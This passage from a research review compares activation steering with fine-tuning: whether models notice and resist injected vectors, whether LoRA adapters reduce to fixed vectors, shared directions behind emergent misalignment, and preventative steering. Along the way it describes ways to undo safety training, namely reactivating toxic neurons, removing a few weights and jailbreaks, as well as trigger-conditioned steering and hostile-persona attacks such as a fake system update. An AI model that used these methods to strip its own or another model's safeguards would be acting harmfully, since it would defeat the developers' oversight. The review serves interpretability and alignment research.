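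Steering caused the restarts, since the models produced none in 7,892 answers without it. The effect also doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar restart rate of 3.6%, though from only 278 answers.

Even in the largest model, more than 96% of the steered answers showed no successful restart. The rate of successful restarts depends heavily on the set-up. It peaked at only 1.0% when McKenzie and colleagues used the same strength for all features instead of tuning it for each, and it rose to 14.8% when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting. The count leaves out silent recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect these, but they didn't rely on it because it marked recovery in many answers where a human rater saw little.

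### Twenty-six features

To find out what drives the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared answers paired with the right questions to answers paired with the wrong ones, and identified 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Silencing these features during steering cut both the share of answers with a restart (from 7.4% to 5.5%) and the ESR rate (from 3.8% to 2.8%) by about a quarter. Silencing random features that were about equally active did not lower either rate (7.9% and 4.2%).

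The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them. They also don't seem to be simple detectors of off-topic text, since several were more active when the answer was on topic.

The evidence from a check on 20 new questions is weaker than the paper suggests. McKenzie and colleagues report that silencing features lowered the ESR rate by 30–45% in this check. In their figures for the full set of 26, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of about 24%. With just under 240 answers in each condition, that is 12 recoveries before silencing and 9 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

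### Is odd text enough?

The model might restart because it notices an error in its text, without detecting the steering itself. It can read what it has already written, and body positions look wrong in an explanation of probability, whatever put them there.

McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continue from them. The model restarted the answer in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved it. When the same model answered the same questions under steering, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to interfere with the correction.

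It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after restarting, while the vector is still pushing it away. For 447 episodes of ESR, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of three kinds of steered text. Answers written from scratch averaged 8.7 points, continuations of a clean, on-topic passage averaged 30.4, and text after a real restart averaged 54.5. They conclude that having on-topic text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance, or the model's own correction might be more helpful context than a generic passage.

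But the comparison favours the real restarts. An episode counts as ESR only if the later attempt scored better, so the 447 episodes exclude the roughly half of restarts that failed. The continuations of clean passages were not selected this way. A fairer test would cut off each answer right after the restart phrase, including answers where the restart failed, then generate several new continuations under steering and score them all.

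### Asking the model whether something was injected

Experiments in which the model has no odd text to read give stronger evidence that models can detect steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. For each of 50 words, he made a vector by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average for other words. A trial succeeded only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

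Other researchers have repeated the experiment in open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers Gemma 3 27B, including a version with its refusal direction removed. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injections, then tested them on new concepts (*Steering Awareness*, 2025). Their best result came from Qwen 2.5 32B, which had detected only 7.9% of injections before the training.

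| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, concept also named | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | 95.5% | 0% |

The control groups for the two largest open-weight models were small. A model with no false alarms in 30 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

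Detection also depends on the model's training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, through its training stages. Before DPO, the model reported injections whether or not there were any. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some real injections.

### What does the model detect?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models may detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone changed their activations. They added trials in which they injected nothing but used a prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of these trials, but in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection.

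Answering "injected" for such a strange prompt is understandable when the only other option is "not injected", but Llama-3.1-70B did little better when it could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. In one version of the test, it labelled 40% of real injections correctly and attributed 38% to a manipulated prompt.

The other criticism is that models often can't identify what was injected. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald also found that steering made Qwen agree to other strange claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it agreed to either claim at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains.

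A signal that only indicates something unusual is a poor basis for resistance, because it doesn't show which way to correct. In most of the experiments, the model was also warned that an injection might happen, but a deployed model would get no such warning. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

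### Noticing without resisting

Rivera and Africa found that training models to detect steering vectors did not help them resist the vectors. They tested five of the trained models on factual questions, with vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often than before the detection training. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25 in Gemma 2 9B.

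Part of this increase comes from how success was measured. Strong steering made the untrained models write gibberish, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning also did damage even without steering, raising the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B complied with from 1% to 23%. To isolate the effect of detection, we would need to compare these models with ones fine-tuned for equally long on something unrelated. Still, the trained models showed no visible resistance to steering, even though they detected it almost perfectly.

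An injection can make a model treat odd text as its own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it didn't belong, and when he asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread earlier in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intended and offered a reason for it. A vector that acts before the model writes may therefore prevent a correction, because the odd output matches the model's earlier activations.

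### Does self-description show that a disposition is integrated?

Trained models can sometimes describe their dispositions. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways, such as making risky decisions. According to Lederman and Mahowald's summary, the models could name these tendencies when asked.

*Self-interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe in detail. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or fridges on behalf of 100 invented people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples showed only the choices. The weights the models later reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Reports from models without this training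 showed almost no correlation, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result.

The researchers asked trained and steered models different questions, so the answers aren't directly comparable. Trained models described their dispositions as their own when asked what they were like. Steered models at best reported that something foreign was present, but the researchers had prompted them to look for it. A fair comparison would put both questions to both kinds of model.

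A steered model might describe itself as well as a trained one. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions after the researchers changed that behaviour. One explanation, which Singh and colleagues discuss, is that the model works out what it would answer and bases its prediction on that. Steering would affect that step too, so a model steered to be brief should predict brief answers. Lederman and Mahowald also cite work by Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) finding that a vector in activation space could capture a fine-tuned model's awareness of its behaviour. If one vector is enough, accurate self-description doesn't require anything that only training can provide.

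A model's self-description may also be separate from the behaviour it describes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training could have stored facts about the model's preferences, which it then looks up. A model could lose either the preference or the stored fact while keeping the other.

Which way a model corrects itself would be better evidence of whether a disposition is integrated. Suppose a model has been made to answer briefly, and a researcher writes the first three paragraphs of a long answer for it. The model should cut the answer short or apologise for the length if it treats brevity as normal, and carry on at length if it treats brevity as a disturbance. The "Tell me more" test by Maiya and colleagues comes close to this. Their trained characters mostly returned after a turn in the ordinary assistant's voice, but they didn't run the test on steered models.

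### Separating detection from error correction

The experiments on restarts vary two things, whether the vector is active and whether the text so far is off topic. These are the shares of answers in which Llama-3.3-70B restarted:

| | Text on topic | Text off topic |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 7.0–13.5% |
| Steering | not reported | 2–3% |

Data for the empty cell would distinguish the two explanations. A model that restarts while all the text so far is on topic must be responding to its activations, since it has no odd text to correct. McKenzie and colleagues already have suitable answers, because they steered the model after clean passages, but they scored those answers only for relevance. They could count the restarts that come before the first off-topic word. If there are none, error correction is the simpler explanation for the restarts they observed.

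Current evidence suggests that error correction explains most of what happens when a model restarts unprompted. Lindsey's results show that activations can carry some signal of an injection before any odd text appears, but the model reports it mainly when asked.

### Would a mild trait set it off?

Both explanations suggest that a model would do little to resist a mild, plausible trait. A short answer to a question about closets doesn't look like an error, so ordinary error correction has nothing to correct. McKenzie and colleagues excluded features for conversational style, such as turning down a request diplomatically, because models have trouble recognising such steering as abnormal. The 3.8% therefore comes from conditions chosen to make steering easy to notice, and the rate for brevity or warmth is probably lower.

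Weak steering is also hard to detect. Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report injected vectors, and it then detected almost none below a strength of 1 but more than 90% at a strength of 2. It missed most vectors that pointed in directions unlike those in its training.

Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal, which seems to contradict this. But his prompt had nothing to do with justice, so the concept was as out of place there as body positions are in a lesson on probability. Herbster and colleagues steered models towards compassion in ten-turn conversations with someone in distress, where kindness fits the context. The trait lasted, although they didn't look for restarts.

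A mild trait could still become noticeable when the task calls for its opposite. If a model steered to be brief answers a request for a full business plan with two sentences, that looks like a mistake, and the model might correct it even if the user doesn't complain. A model trained to be brief might do the same. Researchers could compare the two by giving such requests to a steered and a trained copy that are equally brief on ordinary questions, and counting how often each starts its answer over.

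## Do training and steering change the same things inside the model?

If training and steering changed the same things inside a model, their effects should last about equally long. In some fine-tuned models the two changes are similar, because training mostly adds a nearly fixed vector to the activations. But other trained behaviours largely disappear when researchers replace the trained weights with a vector, which suggests that training made a more complicated change. That change isn't necessarily deeper, since training often leaves the mechanisms behind the old behaviour in place.

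### How an adapter becomes a vector

A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. Split x into its average over many prompts, x̄, and the deviation e on a particular prompt:

BAx = BAx̄ + BAe

The first term, BAx̄, is the same for every prompt, so it is a steering vector. If Ax hardly varies between prompts, Ae is close to zero, so the second term is too, and the adapter mostly just adds BAx̄.

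In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A a single row, so Ax is one number. The adapter always adds a multiple of B, and the prompt affects only which multiple. Suppose B = (0.6, 0.8), A = (0.2, 0.1), and the layer's input x is (10, −1) for a question about cooking, (10, 0) for law and (10, 1) for medicine. The large first entry stands for whatever all prompts have in common. Ax is then 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and the adapter adds (1.14, 1.52), (1.2, 1.6) and (1.26, 1.68). Adding (1.2, 1.6) every time would be off by at most about 5%.

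Adapters of higher rank could add vectors in many directions but don't always do so. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks that test whether a model can apply what it learned in a very different setting. In one, the model learned to pick risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances from an unnamed city to other places and then had to identify the city.

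They trained rank-64 adapters on one layer at a time and recorded what each adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly all lay along one line. They measured this with the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which ignores length and sign, so the result doesn't show that the adapter added the same amount each time.

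A more direct test was to extract that line's direction and add it at a fixed strength, without the adapter. On a task about identifying mathematical functions, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on every task that didn't involve a backdoor.

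These results come mostly from adapters on a single layer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers. On the risk task, a single-layer adapter did as well as an all-layer one. On the city and function tasks, all-layer adapters barely worked, so we can't tell from them whether successful training across many layers would also reduce to a vector.

A trained vector also needn't resemble one that a researcher would compute. For the function task, the obvious vector to compute is the difference between the activations for a function's real name and its codename. The trained vectors had very little in common with that difference, and retraining with a different random seed gave a noticeably different vector. Different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, so similar behaviour in a steered and a trained model doesn't prove that they use the same direction.

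### A shared direction for misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment provides similar evidence. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, describe two earlier results. Turner and colleagues showed that low-rank adapters are enough to cause emergent misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. But a single direction may not capture the whole effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a few dimensions of the steering vectors accounted for most of the harmful effect, but the harm kept growing as the researchers included more dimensions.

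Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the network that produce such a direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time (heads are the parallel units that make up each attention step) from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

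Next they did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

| Training data | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

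The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but misalignment fell a lot in the finance and sports models. In the medical model, more than half of it remained, so other parts of the network must contribute substantially.

The fine-tuned models converge on a similar direction, which a researcher can also add by hand as a steering vector. But in the trained models, several heads in layers 17 to 22 produce part of that direction, and their output depends on the input text. A steering vector adds the direction without involving those heads. Later layers might process the direction in the same way in both cases, while the text still has more influence over it in the trained models.

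### Moral training in one vector

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) tested how much of a trained disposition a single vector can reproduce under pressure. He trained Gemma-2-27B with reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Part of the reward was Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of the model's moral reasoning. In a quarter of the games, the prompt contained a hostile persona, such as one that tells the model to put results before principles.

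The test had 205 scenarios with four choices each, such as whether a shopkeeper should first serve a poor family that needs medicine or a rich customer. Every choice had a score from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more ethical choices. Five personas raised the unmodified model's average score by 0.175, but the trained model's by only 0.030. After training with the same personas but random rewards, the increase was still 0.168, so exposure to the personas alone doesn't explain the result.

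To build the vector, Singh averaged the activations at layer 21 over all the prompts with personas, once in the trained model and once in the original, and subtracted. He added the result to the original model at every token. With a coefficient of 2,000, the rise under attack fell from 0.173 to 0.054:

(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 0.83

The vector thus recovered 83% of the average gain from training. The scores for each persona show where it fell short. The last column gives the drop in score from steering divided by the drop from training.

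| Persona | Unmodified | Steered | Trained | Share of training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-headed pragmatist | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.051 | 64% |
| Famous economist | 0.234 | 0.097 | about 0.05 | about 74% |
| Lord Varys from *Game of Thrones* | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 | 73% |
| Fake system update | 0.257 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 91% |
| Inverted morality | 0.154 | 0.076 | 0.052 | 76% |

Most of these shares are below 83% because the headline figure is calculated after subtracting each model's score without an attack, and that score was lowest for the trained model.

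Singh attributes the remainder to role-play as Varys, because steering lowered the Varys score by only 29%, compared with 51–72% for the other personas. But training didn't protect the model well against Varys either. Relative to training, steering did about as well on Varys as on most of the other personas, and it fell furthest short on the pragmatist. The vector's weakness on Varys therefore seems to come from the training.

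Singh suggests that a single vector can't separate two groups of attention heads with opposite effects. He switched off 160 heads of the trained model one at a time during the Varys attack. The model's choices became clearly less ethical when any one of 25 heads was off, and clearly more ethical when any one of 38 others was. He used only 30 scenarios and a threshold of 0.02, so some of these effects could be due to chance. He also didn't repeat the test with the other personas, so the heads may not be specific to role-play.

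The 83% may also be too high, because Singh tested the vector on the same prompts he used to build it. He also needed a trained model to find the vector, so it is a hybrid of training and steering. When he instead subtracted the trained model's activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts with personas, the resulting vector had no effect.

Steering did have one advantage. At a coefficient of 2,000, it cost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements, while training cost about 10. Larger coefficients did far more damage:

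| Coefficient | Rise in score under attack | Score without attack | ETHICS accuracy | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.063 | 78.0% | 0 of 205 |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 78.0% | 0 of 205 |
| 2,000 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 74.5% | 0 of 205 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 72.5% | 0 of 205 |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.126 | 48.0% | 140 of 205 |
| 16,000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 50.0% | 205 of 205 |

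At 16,000, the personas made no difference, because the model couldn't give a readable answer with or without them. The second column alone would make this model look the most robust.

### One account of both methods

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of collapse that covers steering, LoRA and local fine-tuning alike. They suppose that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region, and that later layers can only make proper use of activations in or near it. A change along the trait's direction makes the trait more likely, whichever method causes it, but a large change also carries the activation out of the region. Their formula for the log-odds of the trait at strength m is

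L(m) = (αm + β)·D(m) + c

D(m) is close to 1 near the region and falls towards 0 outside it. For small m, the log-odds rise linearly, as Bigelow and colleagues also found. For large m, the fall in D has the larger effect. The curves fit the measurements closely for all three methods, but this is less impressive because the formula has nine adjustable parameters once D is written out.

Their results for two vectors are more useful for comparing the methods. They computed one vector as a difference of means and trained the other by SFT, then compared both with LoRA. The psychopathy test has a baseline of 50%.

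| Method | Psychopathy, Gemma | Psychopathy, Qwen | AxBench concept, Gemma | AxBench concept, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 53% | 55% | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Vector trained by SFT | 97% | 97% | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| LoRA trained by SFT | 100% | 99% | 1.76 | 1.49 |

Like the difference of means, the trained vector adds the same thing to every activation, yet it performs almost as well as LoRA and beats it in one column. For traits like these, a fixed vector is enough, and the hard part is finding the right one. When a difference of means falls short of training, the cause may therefore be a poor vector rather than an inherent weakness of steering. However, none of these tests checked whether the trait holds up under pressure.

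### What a fixed vector leaves out

If A in the rank-1 example changes from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 1), the adapter gives much more weight to the second entry of x, which encodes the topic. Ax then becomes 0 for cooking, 1 for law and 2 for medicine.

| Question | Layer input | First adapter adds | Second adapter adds | Average of second adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (10, −1) | (1.14, 1.52) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
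| Law | (10, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Medicine | (10, 1) | (1.26, 1.68) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The second adapter has its full effect in medicine and none in cooking. A vector made from its average effect across the two domains has only half the effect in medicine and an unwanted effect in cooking. Doubling the vector restores the full effect in medicine but also doubles the unwanted one in cooking. This could be one reason steered misalignment spreads so widely, and why training only the last layers kept unsafe advice closer to its original domain.

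Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out when such a translation from weights to vectors succeeds. They multiply an adapter by a strength s and approximate the activation it produces by a straight line:

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·h′(x)

Here h′(x) is the rate at which the activation changes as s rises from zero. Its average over many prompts is the steering vector. At the output of a single adapted layer, h′(x) is BAx, so the average is the BAx̄ derived earlier.

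The approximation has two sources of error. First, the activation may not change in proportion to s, because much of the network's processing is non-linear. The upper limit on this error grows with the curvature of h and with s², so doubling the strength quadruples the limit. Second, the approximation replaces each prompt's own h′(x) with the average, which causes a large error when h′(x) varies a lot between prompts, as it does for the second adapter. Kunda and colleagues designed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that penalises both errors.

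They tested the translation on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. They trained an adapter for each style in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, then applied every combination of the styles. The table shows how often the answers had the intended style when the adapters were combined by ordinary addition.

| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
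|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Vectors made from adapters, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Difference of means, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

HeRD-Merging raised the vectors' average to 46.4% and the adapters' to 79.9%. The vectors made from adapters outperformed difference-of-means vectors, as trained vectors did for Xu and colleagues, but they lost almost half of the adapters' performance.

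Part of that loss could come from steering only one layer. When Kunda and colleagues steered every layer, using HeRD-Merging, Qwen reached 81%, not far below the 92% it reached with adapters. But on Mistral and Gemma, the vectors reached only 35% and 34%, while the adapters reached 79% and 69%. Analogies almost disappeared in those two models, appearing in 0.3% of answers.

Analogies may suffer most because each question needs a different one. Bullet points look much the same whatever the subject, so steering the model the same way every time can produce them. Bas and Novak proposed a similar explanation for why steering could make a model extraverted but couldn't make it imitate Marie Curie. Kunda and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their classifier checked only an answer's style, not whether it made sense.

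A fixed vector can affect some prompts differently from others, because the layers after it respond to the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added it to the last token whether or not the prompt contained the trigger, and the model chose as intended on nearly all new examples of the same task. They suspect that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that the model detects the trigger when there is one.

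### Old mechanisms that stay in place

The case for trained dispositions being deeper assumes that training replaces the mechanism behind the old behaviour. An early study of DPO found otherwise. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small older model, less toxic. They first looked for toxicity in the MLP steps, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors:

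MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

Each neuron i has a key kᵢ that determines when it activates and a vector vᵢ that it then adds to the residual stream. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

DPO left the toxic vectors and every other weight matrix in the model practically unchanged. Many tiny weight changes together shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron's input, kᵢ·x, was 2 before training and the shift subtracts 3. The input is now −1, so the neuron stays almost inactive. If something then adds 2, the neuron fires and writes the same toxic vector. Lee and colleagues report that reactivating these vectors is an easy way to undo the training, and they suggest this helps explain jailbreaks.

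The shift resembles steering, and steering reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. Subtracting a toxicity vector in the last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, while DPO lowered it to 0.208, so steering achieved 85% of DPO's reduction. Both methods worsened the model's prediction of ordinary text by about the same amount.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In GPT-2 and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they set the neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, about half of which moved the model towards toxicity, but the net effect was to reduce it. So DPO doesn't work mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons, though it still leaves the old weights nearly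 unchanged.

In the same four models, subtracting one toxicity vector achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues also directly adjusted large numbers of neurons, based on how each neuron's vector aligned with toxicity. At some settings this matched or beat DPO without any training, but the generated text overlapped less with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. A direct intervention can therefore imitate a change spread across many neurons if it also adjusts many neurons.

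Other kinds of training besides DPO also leave old abilities in place. In 2023, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found that the old abilities were still there, beneath local changes in later layers that they called wrappers. Yang, Sondej and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which removing 3% of selected weights undid a model's safety training.

Training can therefore change the whole network slightly and still be shallow, because a single shift can bring back the old behaviour. Fine-tuning likewise restored behaviours that Glass and colleagues had edited out, without removing the edit itself.

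### What each view predicts about robustness

If training mostly adds a fixed vector, then under Bigelow and colleagues' formula it has no advantage over steering when both start out equal. A trained copy and a steered copy should also fail against the same attacks. Singh's results fit this prediction fairly well, since the Varys persona did the most damage to both. Any advantage of training would come from finding a better vector, and it should disappear when the steered copy uses that vector too.

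If the trained change depends on the input, the trait could last better in one copy than the other even if it starts out equally strong in both, but the trained copy would not always be the one that keeps it. An adapter could learn to push harder toward the trait when the text argues against it, particularly if the training data contained such arguments, as Singh's did. An adapter trained without such text might push less. Suppose a hostile prompt moves the layer's input in the medical example from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The second adapter then adds nothing to support the trait, while a fixed vector adds as much as before. On this view, the variety of the training data should matter more for robustness than the choice between changing weights and changing activations.

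If the bypass findings are right, both kinds of disposition should be vulnerable to anything that reactivates the old mechanism, whether a prompt or a little more training. Spreading the change over many neurons would protect it from the loss of any one of them, but not from a shift that moves them all back together. Trained refusal weakens after further training on school maths, as we would expect on this view.

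Researchers could separate the first two predictions by taking a model with a trained adapter, replacing the adapter in a second copy with its average vector BAx̄, and adjusting the strength until both copies show the trait equally often on each prompt. The vector and the adapter would come from the same data and training run, so if the adapter resisted new counter-instructions for longer, the difference would have to come from how it responds to the input. Singh's experiment comes closest so far, but it tested the vector on the prompts that had produced it and didn't match the two copies' strength before the attacks.

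## Can direct intervention and training be combined to get a firmer disposition?

A developer who has measured a direction for a trait in a model's activations can use it in training as well as in steering. Training can adjust the weights so that the activations move towards the direction, or adjust them while a steering vector is being added to the activations. Some of these combinations withstand pressure better than steering or prompting alone, but mostly when the pressure is of the kind they were designed to withstand.

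### Training towards a measured direction

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, tried to write honesty into Llama-2-13b-chat. He gave the model true-or-false questions twice, once with an honest persona and the right answer and once with a dishonest persona and the wrong one, and took the mean difference in activations as the direction d. Then he trained attention weights in layers 11 to 17 so that the activation h would point along d, using the loss

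0.5 × (1 − cos(h, d)) / 2

The cosine is 1 when h and d point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore 0.25 when the activation is perpendicular to d and 0 when it points the same way. A second, lower-weighted loss rewarded the correct answer letter to keep the model's output from degenerating.

For comparison, Ackerman steered an unmodified copy along the same kind of vector and trained another copy only to produce the correct letter. He then gave the models 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 prompts that encourage lying, such as one in which a travel agent on commission must answer a question about a dirty resort. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each version more honest or less honest than the unmodified model, with ties making up the rest.

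| Version | Ambiguous questions: more / less honest | Temptations to lie: more / less honest |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 60% / 20% | 62% / 38% |
| Trained on answer letters | 30% / 30% | 33% / 24% |
| Trained towards the direction | 65% / 15% | 71% / 19% |

Only the model trained towards the direction was significantly more honest than the unmodified one. It wasn't significantly more honest than the steered model, even with both sets of prompts combined. The model trained on letter answers is also a weak baseline, and critics made the same objection to the baseline for contrastive activation addition. The experiment suggests that training towards an internal direction on true-or-false questions carries over to free text better than training on letter answers does. A model trained on honest written answers might have done as well.

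In an earlier version of the experiment, Ackerman also steered the tuned models towards dishonesty. On questions about common misconceptions, the model trained towards honesty resisted this significantly better than the unmodified model, but the letter-trained model did not. A reader objected that the test favoured the model trained towards honesty, because its training had pushed it away from the same vector that the test applied. The reader suggested using automatically generated hostile prompts instead. Ackerman replied that comparing the two methods directly seemed fair, since he was offering his as an alternative to letter training, the existing method.

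The reply justifies comparing the two methods, but the objection still holds. Suppose training raises the component along d from 0 to 3. Subtracting 2 then puts the tuned model at 1 and the unmodified model at −2. The tuned model looks more resistant, although the subtraction moved both models by the same amount. Ackerman's paper leaves robustness to steering and hostile prompts for future work, and notes that the models tuned towards a direction seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in the prompt.

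### Steering while the model learns

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a less intuitive combination, called preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). When a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that might teach it a bad trait, they add that trait's vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. This aims to preserve the model's existing disposition rather than install a new one.

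Adding a bad trait's vector during training could keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose fitting the training data requires a component of 4 along the trait's direction, and training adjusts the model until its own component plus the vector's equals 4. The larger the vector's component, the smaller the one the model has to learn.

| Model's component before training | Vector adds | Training changes the model by | Component left when the vector is gone |
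|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The model learns the trait when it is trained without a vector. At a vector strength of 3, it has nothing left to learn, and at higher strengths training moves the model away from the trait. In the last row, the model has the trait before training, and training removes it.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this account in *Shifting the Gradient* by training Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers, such as advice on breaking down someone's mental resistance. The cosine between the trait's vector and the direction in which training pushes the activations was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with it, so the vector did reverse the push. After training, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without the vector and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place. In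 a model that already had the trait, the score ended 61 points lower after further training with the vector than after the same training without it (last row of the table).

They also altered the gradient itself, with no vector present, by changing its component along the trait's direction. When they forced that component to point away from the trait, training on the evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to point towards the trait, even harmless data produced a score of 97.7, though doing this on the evil data badly damaged coherence. Deleting the component made little difference, and the model still scored 89.6. The model evidently has other ways to learn the trait, much as the models of Glass and colleagues recovered a behaviour while the edit against it stayed in the weights.

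Preventative steering also blocks some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used capitals 99% of the time. With preventative steering strong enough to cut evil to about a third, it used them 51% of the time.

The alternative is to train normally and steer against the trait afterwards. Chen and Arditi compared this with steering during training in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about recent events, which also made it hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring its hallucination score back to the original level of about 20. At that level, the model steered during training got 79% of the new facts right and the one steered afterwards got 37%, compared with 93% for the model without steering.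 Steering afterwards also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, while steering during training preserved it.

This comparison evaluates the two methods at the same level of the trait, which few studies do. Its result makes sense if stating a newly learned fact and inventing one both require a tendency to say unfamiliar things. Steering after training would then suppress that tendency in every answer, while steering during training would supply it as the model learns the facts.

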